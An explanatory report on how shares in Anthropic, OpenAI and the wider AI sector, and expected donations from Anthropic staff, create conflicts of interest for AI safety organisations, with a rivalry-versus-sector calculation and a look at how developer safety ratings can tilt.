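# Stakes in a single AI developer versus the whole AI sector

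## Shares in AI developers held by safety organisations and their funders

AI safety organisations study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and try to reduce them. Some test models before release, some publish grades of AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), and others campaign for new laws or a halt to development. Most are nonprofits funded by donations. A growing part of the donors' wealth consists of shares in the developers that these organisations judge, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

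A share is a slice of ownership in a company. It carries a claim on the same slice of the profits and usually a vote on the company's affairs, and the holder can sell it at the market price once the company is listed on a stock exchange. An endowment is a pool of investments that a nonprofit keeps to fund its work over many years. Universities and large foundations mostly spread theirs over hundreds of companies. A nonprofit whose endowment arrives as a gift of Anthropic shares instead starts with a single-developer stake, which is a holding whose value depends mainly on one AI developer. Until the nonprofit sells the shares, its future budget rises and falls with their price.

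That creates a conflict of interest, which exists when someone trusted to judge impartially stands to gain from one answer, whether or not the prospect of gain affects their judgment. A food critic who owns a tenth of a restaurant has a conflict when she reviews it, even if her review is harsh. An honest track record doesn't remove the conflict, because it comes from her position rather than her character.

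Safety organisations come to hold a developer's shares mostly because their most likely donors receive a large part of their pay in shares. Anthropic's staff also have unusually close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a dollar does the most good and that has long funded AI safety work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's San Francisco conferences in early 2026, more than twice the combined figure for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. American tax law also favours giving shares over cash, because a donor who gives away shares that have risen in value generally owes no capital gains tax on the rise, but selling them first would trigger it. Anthropic also adds shares of its own when employees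 give theirs.

### Who holds what in December 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It announced a price of $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total raised by the listing and a private sale to seven technology companies at nearly $120 billion.

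Anthropic's largest outside owners are technology companies. Zinner, working from the final prospectus (the document a company must give investors before a listing), put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them, and each of the seven co-founders has more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

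Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted roughly 1.69 billion shares among them, which makes the pledge worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The pledges are not binding. Anthropic told investors that they are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing, amounts and recipients still open. The founders would keep their control even if they gave the shares away, because they jointly hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Sataua calculated that a founder could part with 98% of a personal stake and still have a say in how the group casts that vote.

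A second pool of shares is held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) set out plans in October 2026 to give the fund 5% of the company's shares, and Anthropic had transferred them by the time it listed. The fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final prospectus. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity. Anthropic's board decides on payouts until it has approved separate rules for the fund, after which four managers decide. The first four are chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

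The board may also add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from $83, so the first milestone is $124.50. The closing price must stay above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and the average over the last ten days before the transfer must also exceed it. A 50% rise would increase the value of the existing 5% by half, and an extra 2% would add about two-fifths more shares, so the fund would roughly double. Anyone hoping for a grant from it therefore has proportionally more to gain from Anthropic's success than an ordinary shareholder has.

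Shares given by employees are the most likely to reach safety organisations, though nobody has published a breakdown by cause. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its matching programme, which adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. A gift of 1,000 shares from an early employee can therefore become 4,000, worth $332,000 at the listing price. The added shares are Class N. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, Class N shares carry the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except voting rights, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated party. A charity that receives Class N shares therefore has a financial stake in Anthropic but no formal influence over it. 日本時事新聞 reported that the programme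 cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses.

Most of this money is not yet available because of lock-ups, periods after a stock market listing during which insiders may not sell or give away their shares. For most Anthropic holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days, until the middle of May 2027, and could end earlier once the company has reported its first-quarter results. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, with part of their shares eligible for release at around 180 days. As an exception, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, NPR found. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees can neither sell nor donate the bulk of their shares until spring. Grants may come later still, because many donors use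 donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which donors recommend grants and which have no yearly payout requirement.

The news site TechCrunch estimated the combined value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match, and Canelakes recalculated it as Anthropic's share price moved. The total was $156 billion at about $95 a share and $144 billion two trading days later, at $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes the amount recipients would eventually get by about $1.6 billion. These figures exclude the founders' pledge. Most of the money may well go to global health, animal welfare or displaced workers, but if 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that has long been the largest funder of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since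 2014.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds about 26% of the company. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, that stake is worth roughly $220 billion, about three times the current value of Anthropic's fund. The estimate is less certain than the one for Anthropic's fund because OpenAI's shares have no daily market price. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed the plan.

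Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round and are major funders of AI safety work. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund this work through Coefficient Giving, while Tallinn makes grants to recipients that include organisations that grade AI developers. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* listed Tallinn among the backers who stood to gain from the listing. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Pollard, who relayed the statement, noted that the nonprofit's name remains undisclosed.

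Tallinn has publicly defended his approach, which he describes as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that prominent AI founders can easily raise money without him, that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs that giving most if AI advances quickly. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans, but also because he worried that a stake would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn's argument seems sound regarding the effect of his money on Anthropic, which would probably have found other backers. It doesn't address Dai's worry about bias, which applies however easily the company could have raised the money elsewhere.

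### Owning shares, depending on an owner, hoping for a gift

An organisation can be tied to a developer's shares in quite different ways, though people tend to call them all "Anthropic money".

A safety organisation or funder may own shares in an AI developer. The OpenAI Foundation does, and so does the unnamed nonprofit that took over the Moskovitz and Tuna stake. Any safety organisation that accepts donated shares in a developer also owns them until it sells. Ownership is the easiest tie to see because the holding has a size and a price, and the organisation can disclose or get rid of it.

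A safety organisation's funder may also own shares in an AI developer. A research group that lives on Tallinn's grants has no claim on his shares, but the amount he can give rises and falls with their value. The group cannot sell those shares and may not know how many he has. Moskovitz and Tuna have transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, so they no longer gain personally if the company prospers. But if the nonprofit one day spends the proceeds on causes like AI safety, the field's budget will still depend on Anthropic's share price. Outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit will do this, because they don't know which one it is.

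Finally, an organisation may own no shares and have no funder who owns any, but hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. Many safety organisations are probably in this position in December 2026, while the lock-up is still running. In some ways this is the strongest of the ties, although it looks like the weakest. Suppose a group owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and publishes a report harsh enough to lower the price by 0.1%. The group loses $10,000 but still has its shares. If it instead owned no shares but expected $10 million in gifts from Anthropic staff over the next few years, the same report could put those donors off and cost the group the full $10 million.

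Rules about ownership can miss a reviewer's dependence on donations from a developer's staff. A February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing the risks of its models, added a provision for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He has pointed out that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kind of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. On a plain reading, a reviewer with no shares could meet the requirement while expecting a good part of next year's budget to come from Anthropic's staff.

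Safety organisations had no common policy on such gifts when Transformer asked around in March 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and told the magazine that in practice it had been stricter than that. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from developers' employees. (Transformer has a tie of its own to declare, and does: Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

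It is unclear whether donors would punish criticism. The magazine thought it reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, would see little of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. As a rejected applicant, she is not a neutral source, and the grantmaker may have had other reasons to decline. Anthropic also has thousands of employees with differing views, and some may give to the company's critics. Still, donors can discourage criticism without coordinating or intending to, as long as most of them favour work that fits their own view of AI and organisations can guess what that view is.

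### The 2025 warning about Anthropic

An early and fairly complete statement of the worry appeared in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), posted there under a pseudonym on March 30, accused the company of playing down its links to effective altruism. One commenter replied that public relations mattered less than the money, since people sympathetic to the movement might hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another commenter, posting as Jason, saw a problem in that figure.

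Jason conceded that it is "a little awkward to ascribe conflicts of interest to movements". But he thought the term applied when people believe their allies hold vast wealth in one company and hope those allies will spend it on shared causes. He expected the conflict to lead to "pulling punches on Anthropic, punching extra-hard on OpenAI" or slanting policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Even if the funders did nothing, people might hold back criticism merely because an actual or potential funder had ties to Anthropic.

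Jason also argued that even if everyone behaves impeccably, a reasonable outsider who learns of the tie will discount what the movement says about AI companies. The movement would then have to show that its work is unbiased, which is hard in a technical field that changes quickly, and a rival such as OpenAI would have good reason to keep raising the issue. He would not treat effective altruists as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded, but that matters little because neither is one of the movement's causes, whereas AI is one of its main ones. The only remedy he offered, without much confidence, was some kind of firewall between funders with Anthropic ties and the people who decide on grants.

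Others in the discussion disagreed about how far good values protect people from the influence of money. Jason thought people should assume the protection is weak until someone proves otherwise. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, found this too gloomy, arguing that power does not corrupt every leader equally and that choosing good leaders matters. Elmore complained that effective altruists don't take conflicts of interest seriously because they believe they can reason their way past them. An Anthropic employee said that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with effective altruism.

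The employee's observation is the best evidence against Jason in the exchange. It rules out the broadest version of his claim, that the whole movement is lenient towards Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against the narrower version, that organisations expecting Anthropic money are lenient, because the fiercest critics may be those who expect none. Jason cited no case of a softened grade or a slanted proposal. He argued from incentives, and those have grown a great deal since. Anthropic was worth an estimated $61.5 billion when he wrote, about a twenty-fourth of its value at the listing.

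Each of the distortions he feared depends on the money being in Anthropic specifically. A sector-wide holding, spread over many AI companies roughly in proportion to their market value, would gain little when Anthropic takes business from OpenAI. It would still gain when the whole sector grows, so its owner has a reason to dislike rules or pauses that slow every developer at once.

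## How to separate an interest in one developer from an interest in the whole sector

With a short calculation, an owner of AI shares can split any dollar gain or loss into a part that comes from one developer beating another and a part that comes from the whole sector growing or shrinking.

### The calculation

A developer's value equals its share of the sector multiplied by the sector's total value. If the sector is worth $3 trillion and one developer makes up half of it, that developer is worth $1.5 trillion. Write V for the developer's value, s for its share and T for the sector's total, and add a prime (′) for the same quantities after some event. Then:

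V′ − V = s′T′ − sT

V′ − V = (s′ − s)T′ + s(T′ − T)

The (s′ − s) term is the rivalry effect, the change in value when business moves from one developer to another and the sector's total stays the same. The (T′ − T) term is the sector effect, the change in value when the total rises or falls. The split is exact for events of any size. When the share and the total change at once, the two effects overlap slightly, and the overlap is included in the rivalry term. For small changes, the overlap is negligible.

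A portfolio works the same way. Suppose an organisation owns a fraction h of each developer, where h can differ from one developer to the next. Adding up the developers gives:

Change in the holding = T′ × [sum of h(s′ − s)] + (T′ − T) × [sum of hs]

If the organisation owns the same fraction of every developer, as it does when it holds them in proportion to market value, the first bracket becomes h times the sum of all the changes in share. That sum is zero because the shares add up to 100% both before and after. The rivalry effect is therefore zero, and the holding changes by h(T′ − T).

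Spreading money across the sector doesn't reduce the sector effect, though. If every developer loses 20% of its value, an owner with $100 million in AI developers' shares loses $20 million, no matter how they divided the money. The owner can reduce that loss only by moving money out of AI.

### A worked example with three developers

In this invented example, developers A, B and C are worth $1,500 billion, $1,000 billion and $500 billion. One organisation has a single-developer stake of $100 million in A. Another has a sector-wide holding of $100 million, divided among the developers in proportion to their values, with $50 million in A, $33.3 million in B and $16.7 million in C.

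| Event | Rivalry effect on the stake in A | Sector effect on the stake in A | Net change, stake in A | Net change, sector-wide holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad safety grade moves $60 billion of value from A to B | −$4.0m | 0 | −$4.0m | 0 |
| A pause cuts every developer's value by 20% | 0 | −$20.0m | −$20.0m | −$20.0m |
| A licensing rule shrinks the sector by 5% but lifts A's share from 50% to 54% | +$7.6m | −$5.0m | +$2.6m | −$5.0m |

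A bad grade for developer A lowers A's value by 4% and raises developer B's by 6%. The sector-wide holding loses $2 million on A and gains $2 million on B, so its owner has no financial reason to care what grade A gets. An organisation with $100 million of B would gain $6 million, which gives it a motive to grade A harshly.

The pause lowers the value of both holdings equally. A 20% loss is a guess, but not an outlandish one. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations at a 15% discount rate, meaning that each year of waiting divides the present value of future money by 1.15. At that rate, a pause that postponed all of a developer's future income and spending by one year would cut its value by about 13%. A delay of about 19 months would cut it by 20%.

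People are most likely to misjudge the licensing rule. It shrinks the sector from $3,000 billion to $2,850 billion but raises A's share from 50% to 54%, so A's value rises from $1,500 billion to $1,539 billion. The organisation that owns A gains from a rule that costs the industry $150 billion, and it could sincerely claim that supporting the rule goes against its own interests. Its stake gains value whenever the rule lifts A's share above about 52.6%. If B and C shrink in proportion, an organisation with $100 million of B loses $12.6 million from the same rule.

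In practice, B's gain rarely matches A's loss exactly. A damning report on A might make some customers wary of AI in general, so that A loses $60 billion and B gains only $40 billion. The sector-wide holding then loses about $670,000, which is only a sixth of what the stake in A loses.

Developers with no publicly traded shares are a bigger complication. Suppose B is unlisted, as OpenAI is in December 2026. An organisation that spreads $100 million over the listed developers then owns $75 million of A and $25 million of C. When the bad grade moves $60 billion from A to B, the organisation loses $3 million, three-quarters of the loss on the pure stake in A. A fund that tracks listed AI companies can therefore look neutral between developers and still give its owner an interest in OpenAI doing badly.

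### Companies that own parts of each other

Real AI companies own parts of each other, unlike A, B and C in the example. Google makes the Gemini models and also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $200 billion at the listing price. In July 2026 Google said it also held $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares, according to a news brief that ran with The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. A share in Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore gives its holder an interest in at least three developers.

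If $60 billion of value moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Alphabet would lose about $8 billion through its Anthropic shares, even if it kept all its own customers. If the same $60 billion moved from Anthropic to Google's own AI business, Alphabet would gain about $52 billion after subtracting the loss on those shares. An organisation that holds Alphabet shares therefore has some reason to treat Anthropic leniently, and a much stronger reason to treat Google leniently.

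Chip and computing suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. According to Zinner, seven companies bought shares privately alongside the listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. AMD paid $2.5 billion for its shares and Broadcom paid about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers financing to help pay for it.

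As Peterson notes, investors like these can gain from their sales to a developer as well as from its shares. The sales may well matter more. Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so some suppliers' shareholders probably depend more on Anthropic paying its bills than on its share price. Microsoft has an interest in both of the main rivals. It owns Anthropic shares, and OpenAI pays Microsoft part of its revenue, up to a fixed total, under a contract that runs through 2030.

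Because of cross-holdings, buying the same fraction of every AI company also doesn't produce a neutral portfolio. An organisation that did this would own Anthropic both directly and through Amazon, which has 14.6%, and Google, so its exposure to Anthropic would be 1.28 times what it intended. Index funds usually correct for this by excluding large strategic stakes when they calculate how much of a company to hold.

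Nobody outside the companies can trace all of these links. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract ties among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They warn that some money may travel in circles, as when one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, which can inflate the value of all three. They also caution that public documents leave out private deals. An organisation that traces its shares to the developers behind them will therefore get only an estimate, but even a rough estimate is better than treating Alphabet as a single developer.

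### How far AI share prices move together

AI shares in late 2026 often rose and fell together but also often moved independently, so both the sector effect and the rivalry effect matter in practice.

Investors widely saw Anthropic as a stand-in for AI shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). On November 20, its first full day of trading, its shares fell 8.5%. Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 14% the same day and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3%. Four days later, Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI companies fell together again while much of the market rose, according to Choe's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026).

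On November 23, Anthropic's shares slipped 1.4% while several other AI stocks rose sharply. Nvidia rose 31.5% after its board reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had left amid a scandal. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose 22.3%, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Alphabet and Meta each gained more than 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) pointed to Anthropic's governance and the supply of new shares as possible reasons for its fall. Neither has much to do with customers choosing Gemini over Claude, so a one-day gap between two companies' share prices is weak evidence that one is taking customers from the other.

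By mid-morning on December 2, the pattern had reversed. Anthropic was up 5.7% from the day's opening price while Nvidia was down 1.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). Analysts would normally separate the two effects by comparing a company's daily price changes with the sector's over several months to see how much of its movement the sector explains. Anthropic had traded for barely two weeks, far too short a period for that comparison.

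Companies that were already listed have a longer record, and their share prices have been moving more independently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI trade is over*, cited an analysis by the bank Goldman Sachs of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The correlation between their share prices, a measure of how closely they move together, had fallen sharply by April 2026. The asset manager Natixis described the correlations among the largest cloud companies as the lowest since ChatGPT's launch.

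In 2025, a basket of companies tied to OpenAI rose 74% and a basket tied to Alphabet rose 146%, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who had put equal sums into both would have made 110%, five times the 22% gain of the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on that exchange. Choosing only one basket would have raised or lowered that return by 36 percentage points. On these numbers, the common gain was about three times as large as the effect of choosing one basket, but the baskets consist largely of partners and suppliers, so they are only a rough guide to the developers themselves.

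In July 2026, a measure of how sharply investors expected individual American shares to swing passed 50, compared with a ten-year average of about 32. Expected swings in the overall index barely changed, according to Axios' *How AI explains recent stock market weirdness* (2026), because gains at companies that investors saw as AI winners offset losses at those they saw as losers. A sector-wide holding removes the rivalry effect in the same way, because the gains and losses within it cancel out.

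The calm ended when new Chinese models raised the question of whether cheaper products could compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and shares tied to building AI infrastructure tumbled. Competition can reduce the sector's total revenue as well as redistribute it, because a customer who switches to a cheaper model spends less on AI. Even during the autumn's steep falls, individual companies' shares kept moving separately. *Dispersion trades weather AI selloff, for now* (Bartholomew, 2026) reports that some traders who had bet on this gained almost 7%.

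Investors seem to see regulation as a threat to the whole sector. The Associated Press listed possible tighter rules from Congress and the states among the worries weighing on AI shares in November, and Bomey pointed to midterm voters' support for moratoriums on new data centres. But AI news may not affect every company equally. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks to test whether American companies more exposed to such news earned different returns, and found that this depended on the type of risk.

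The sector effect also reaches well beyond AI companies. Caterpillar, whose construction equipment goes into data centres, rose 7.2% on the day of Huang's return, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.7%. Fund managers have complained that it is hard to find investments with no link to AI, according to Goldman Sachs' *Three new stock themes are in focus as the AI trade gyrates*. A safety organisation with its savings in an ordinary American index fund has a diluted, perhaps unintended, interest in the AI sector.

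### Whether the incentive is too small to matter

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it irrelevant, because a nonprofit with a few dozen staff can't do much to a company as large as Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. If nothing the nonprofit publishes moves Anthropic's share price, it has no financial reason to bias its judgments.

One test is to multiply the stake by a plausible price effect. If an organisation with $100 million of Anthropic shares publishes a harsh report that lowers the price by 0.1%, it loses $100,000. Even 0.1% is a high estimate, since it means that one report wiped out $1.5 billion of value. A campaign for new laws instead changes the chance of a loss. If it raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, and a pause would cut AI shares by 20%, the expected loss is 0.2% of the holding, or $200,000, whether the $100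 million is all in Anthropic or spread over the sector.

These sums are small for an organisation with $100 million and trivial for one with $2 million of shares. The sceptic is right about most direct holdings, but the argument fails for the largest owners. A 0.1% fall costs Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund about $70 million and the OpenAI Foundation about $220 million, enough to pay for a lot of safety research.

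It also leaves out gifts from the developer's staff, which a harsh report can put at risk even when it hardly moves the share price. Losing only some of those gifts can outweigh the loss on the shares. Suppose a group owns $2 million of Anthropic shares and expects $15 million from Anthropic employees over the next three years. Its report lowers the share price by 0.1% and puts off enough donors to cut the expected gifts by a tenth. The group loses $2,000 on its shares and $1.5 million in gifts. Anthropic's share price would have to fall by 75% for the two losses to be equal.

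Nobody knows how donors would react, but even a small reaction could outweigh the loss on the shares. If the report cut expected gifts by only 1%, the group would lose $150,000, or 75 times its loss on the shares. The size argument is therefore a good reason for a small organisation to worry less about the shares and more about the gifts. If it sells its shares but still counts on the staff's donations, it keeps the larger of its two interests.

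The multiplication measures only what an organisation stands to gain by acting differently, and bias in judgment may not depend on that at all. On the morning of December 2, a $100 million stake in Anthropic gained about $5.7 million in under an hour. A director who watched that happen would know that nothing the organisation published had caused it, but she might still find the next piece of bad news about Anthropic a little harder to believe.

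### Joe Carlsmith's two exposures

Public statements about conflicts of interest in AI usually mention only shares in one company. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, left Open Philanthropy, the predecessor of Coefficient Giving, after nearly seven years to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that owning shares in an AI company could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He added that the same worry applies, in "different and less direct ways", to investments that rise and fall with AI in general, and disclosed that he already owned some.

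He explains in a footnote that he thought the two differ because someone inside an AI company, especially someone with influence over its safety decisions, can directly affect how the company trades safety against the value of its own shares. In the multiplication above, a dollar of Anthropic shares and a dollar of Nvidia shares are equally large stakes, but an Anthropic employee has a far larger effect on Anthropic's price than on Nvidia's.

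That reasoning applies better to Carlsmith's job than to some safety organisations. A group that grades developers by name is in a weaker version of his position, because its work bears on particular companies. But if a group campaigning for a worldwide pause succeeds, every AI share falls, so the group's sector-wide holding is as directly at stake as a holding in any one developer.

Carlsmith gave no amounts, so readers can't tell which of his exposures is larger. His remedy was to arrange his spending and commitments so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic, or if either its shares or the wider AI industry lost value. That makes a loss easier to bear, but he would still be richer without one, and he conceded that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking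 shares at all, when his own work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

In the same statement, Carlsmith wrote that a wiser world would not let any company, Anthropic included, build superintelligence with today's knowledge, and that he supported global restraint. Such a policy would probably reduce the value of both his holdings, so he plainly wasn't keeping quiet to protect them. But he wrote this before his first day at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of how he might judge a close call after several years there.

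### Classifying a decision

An organisation can sort any decision by the interests it touches in five steps, using rough guesses where it has no data.

1. List everything that depends on the value of AI developers, including shares, the holdings of major funders and any gifts the organisation realistically expects. Trace shares in companies like Alphabet or Microsoft to the developers behind them.
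2. Ask whether the decision could move business from one developer to another. It usually could in a specific-party matter, which is a decision about named companies, such as a grade or a contract. It also could in a general matter, a decision about a whole class of companies, if a rule would cost some of them more than others. If so, there is a rivalry effect.
3. Ask whether the decision could change the total value of the sector. If so, there is a sector effect.
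4. Estimate both effects in dollars, multiply them by the chance that the organisation's choice makes the difference, and add them up. They may point in opposite directions, as they do for the licensing rule.
5. Estimate separately what the decision could do to expected gifts, and compare that figure with the effect on the shares.

Suppose a group with $20 million of Anthropic shares is deciding whether to endorse compulsory audits for all large developers. It guesses that audits would take 1% off the sector's value but raise Anthropic's share of the sector by 3%, say from 40% to 41.2%, because smaller rivals would struggle with the cost. Anthropic would then be worth about 2% more, and the group's shares would gain about $400,000. If the endorsement raises the chance of the law passing by half a percentage point, the group's expected gain is $2,000. The group also hopes for $3 million in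 donations from Anthropic employees, most of whom favour audits. If the endorsement raises the chance of those donations by five percentage points, it is worth another $150,000. The group therefore has a financial interest in endorsing audits, and almost all of it comes from the donations.

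## Grading and ranking developers while holding shares in one

A safety rating is a published grade, score or ranking of AI developers on how they handle risk. Because it compares companies by name, it is one of the clearest cases of the rivalry effect that a safety organisation will meet. A rater that owns Anthropic shares gains when Anthropic's grade goes up or OpenAI's goes down.

Two nonprofits publish unusually detailed ratings. SaferAI, based in France, scores developers' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

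The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the same month. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks seven outside experts to grade developers from A+ to F in six domains. It averages their grades within each domain and then averages the domain scores.

| Developer | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade, Winter 2025 |
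|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

### How a rating can tilt without a false statement

The choice of criteria determines much of the result. One of the Index's 37 indicators covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that lets anyone download its models can hardly do well on that. Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index's approach penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute could fairly reply that a safeguard is weaker if anyone can remove it. Both positions are reasonable, so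 a rater with a stake could adopt whichever one suited it, and nobody could show that the choice was dishonest.

Grades also depend on how demanding the standard is. LCFI, a research centre at Cambridge, gave Anthropic 82% in an earlier exercise that compared developers' policies with a list of best practices. SaferAI's 34% is much lower partly because its criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their standards.

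Even the wording of the evidence can bias a grade. For the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers an evidence sheet on company structure. The entry for Anthropic cited the company's own announcements and described its structure as "Finetuned for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind". It noted that stockholders could change the arrangement but quoted no critics. OpenAI's entry was longer and described outside resistance to its restructuring. Google DeepMind's entry was a single line identifying it as a for-profit company within Google. Each entry is defensible, but a reviewer who read only the sheet would form a more favorable impression of Anthropic.

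Weights are easier to check, at least where the rater publishes them. In July 2025, risk identification counted for 25% of SaferAI's total, and Meta scored higher on it than Anthropic, 33% to 28%, according to a score sheet published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). SaferAI's overall scores that month were 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta. With those scores, Meta would have overtaken Anthropic only if risk identification had counted for more than about 79% of the total, so no plausible change to that weight alone would have put Meta ahead.

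Nobody outside the institute can repeat that exercise within a domain of the Index, because reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The ranking looks sturdy across domains, since Anthropic leads in five of the six. The letter grades are more fragile. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C, and 2.30 would have been a C+. If four reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by marking OpenAI two steps higher in it.

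Raters must also decide how to score missing evidence. SaferAI gives 0% for any principle that a framework does not mention, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company that does careful work without documenting it therefore scores the same as one that does nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match actual practice. The Index has a similar problem, as the institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine developers answered its survey, and answering is one of the indicators. The institute also concedes that it must assume developers' official reports are truthful.

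Scoring undisclosed items as failures gives companies a good reason to publish, which is probably why both raters do it. It also helps developers that publish a lot, and the institute describes Anthropic's transparency as industry-leading. Leaving undisclosed items out of the average would help companies that publish less.

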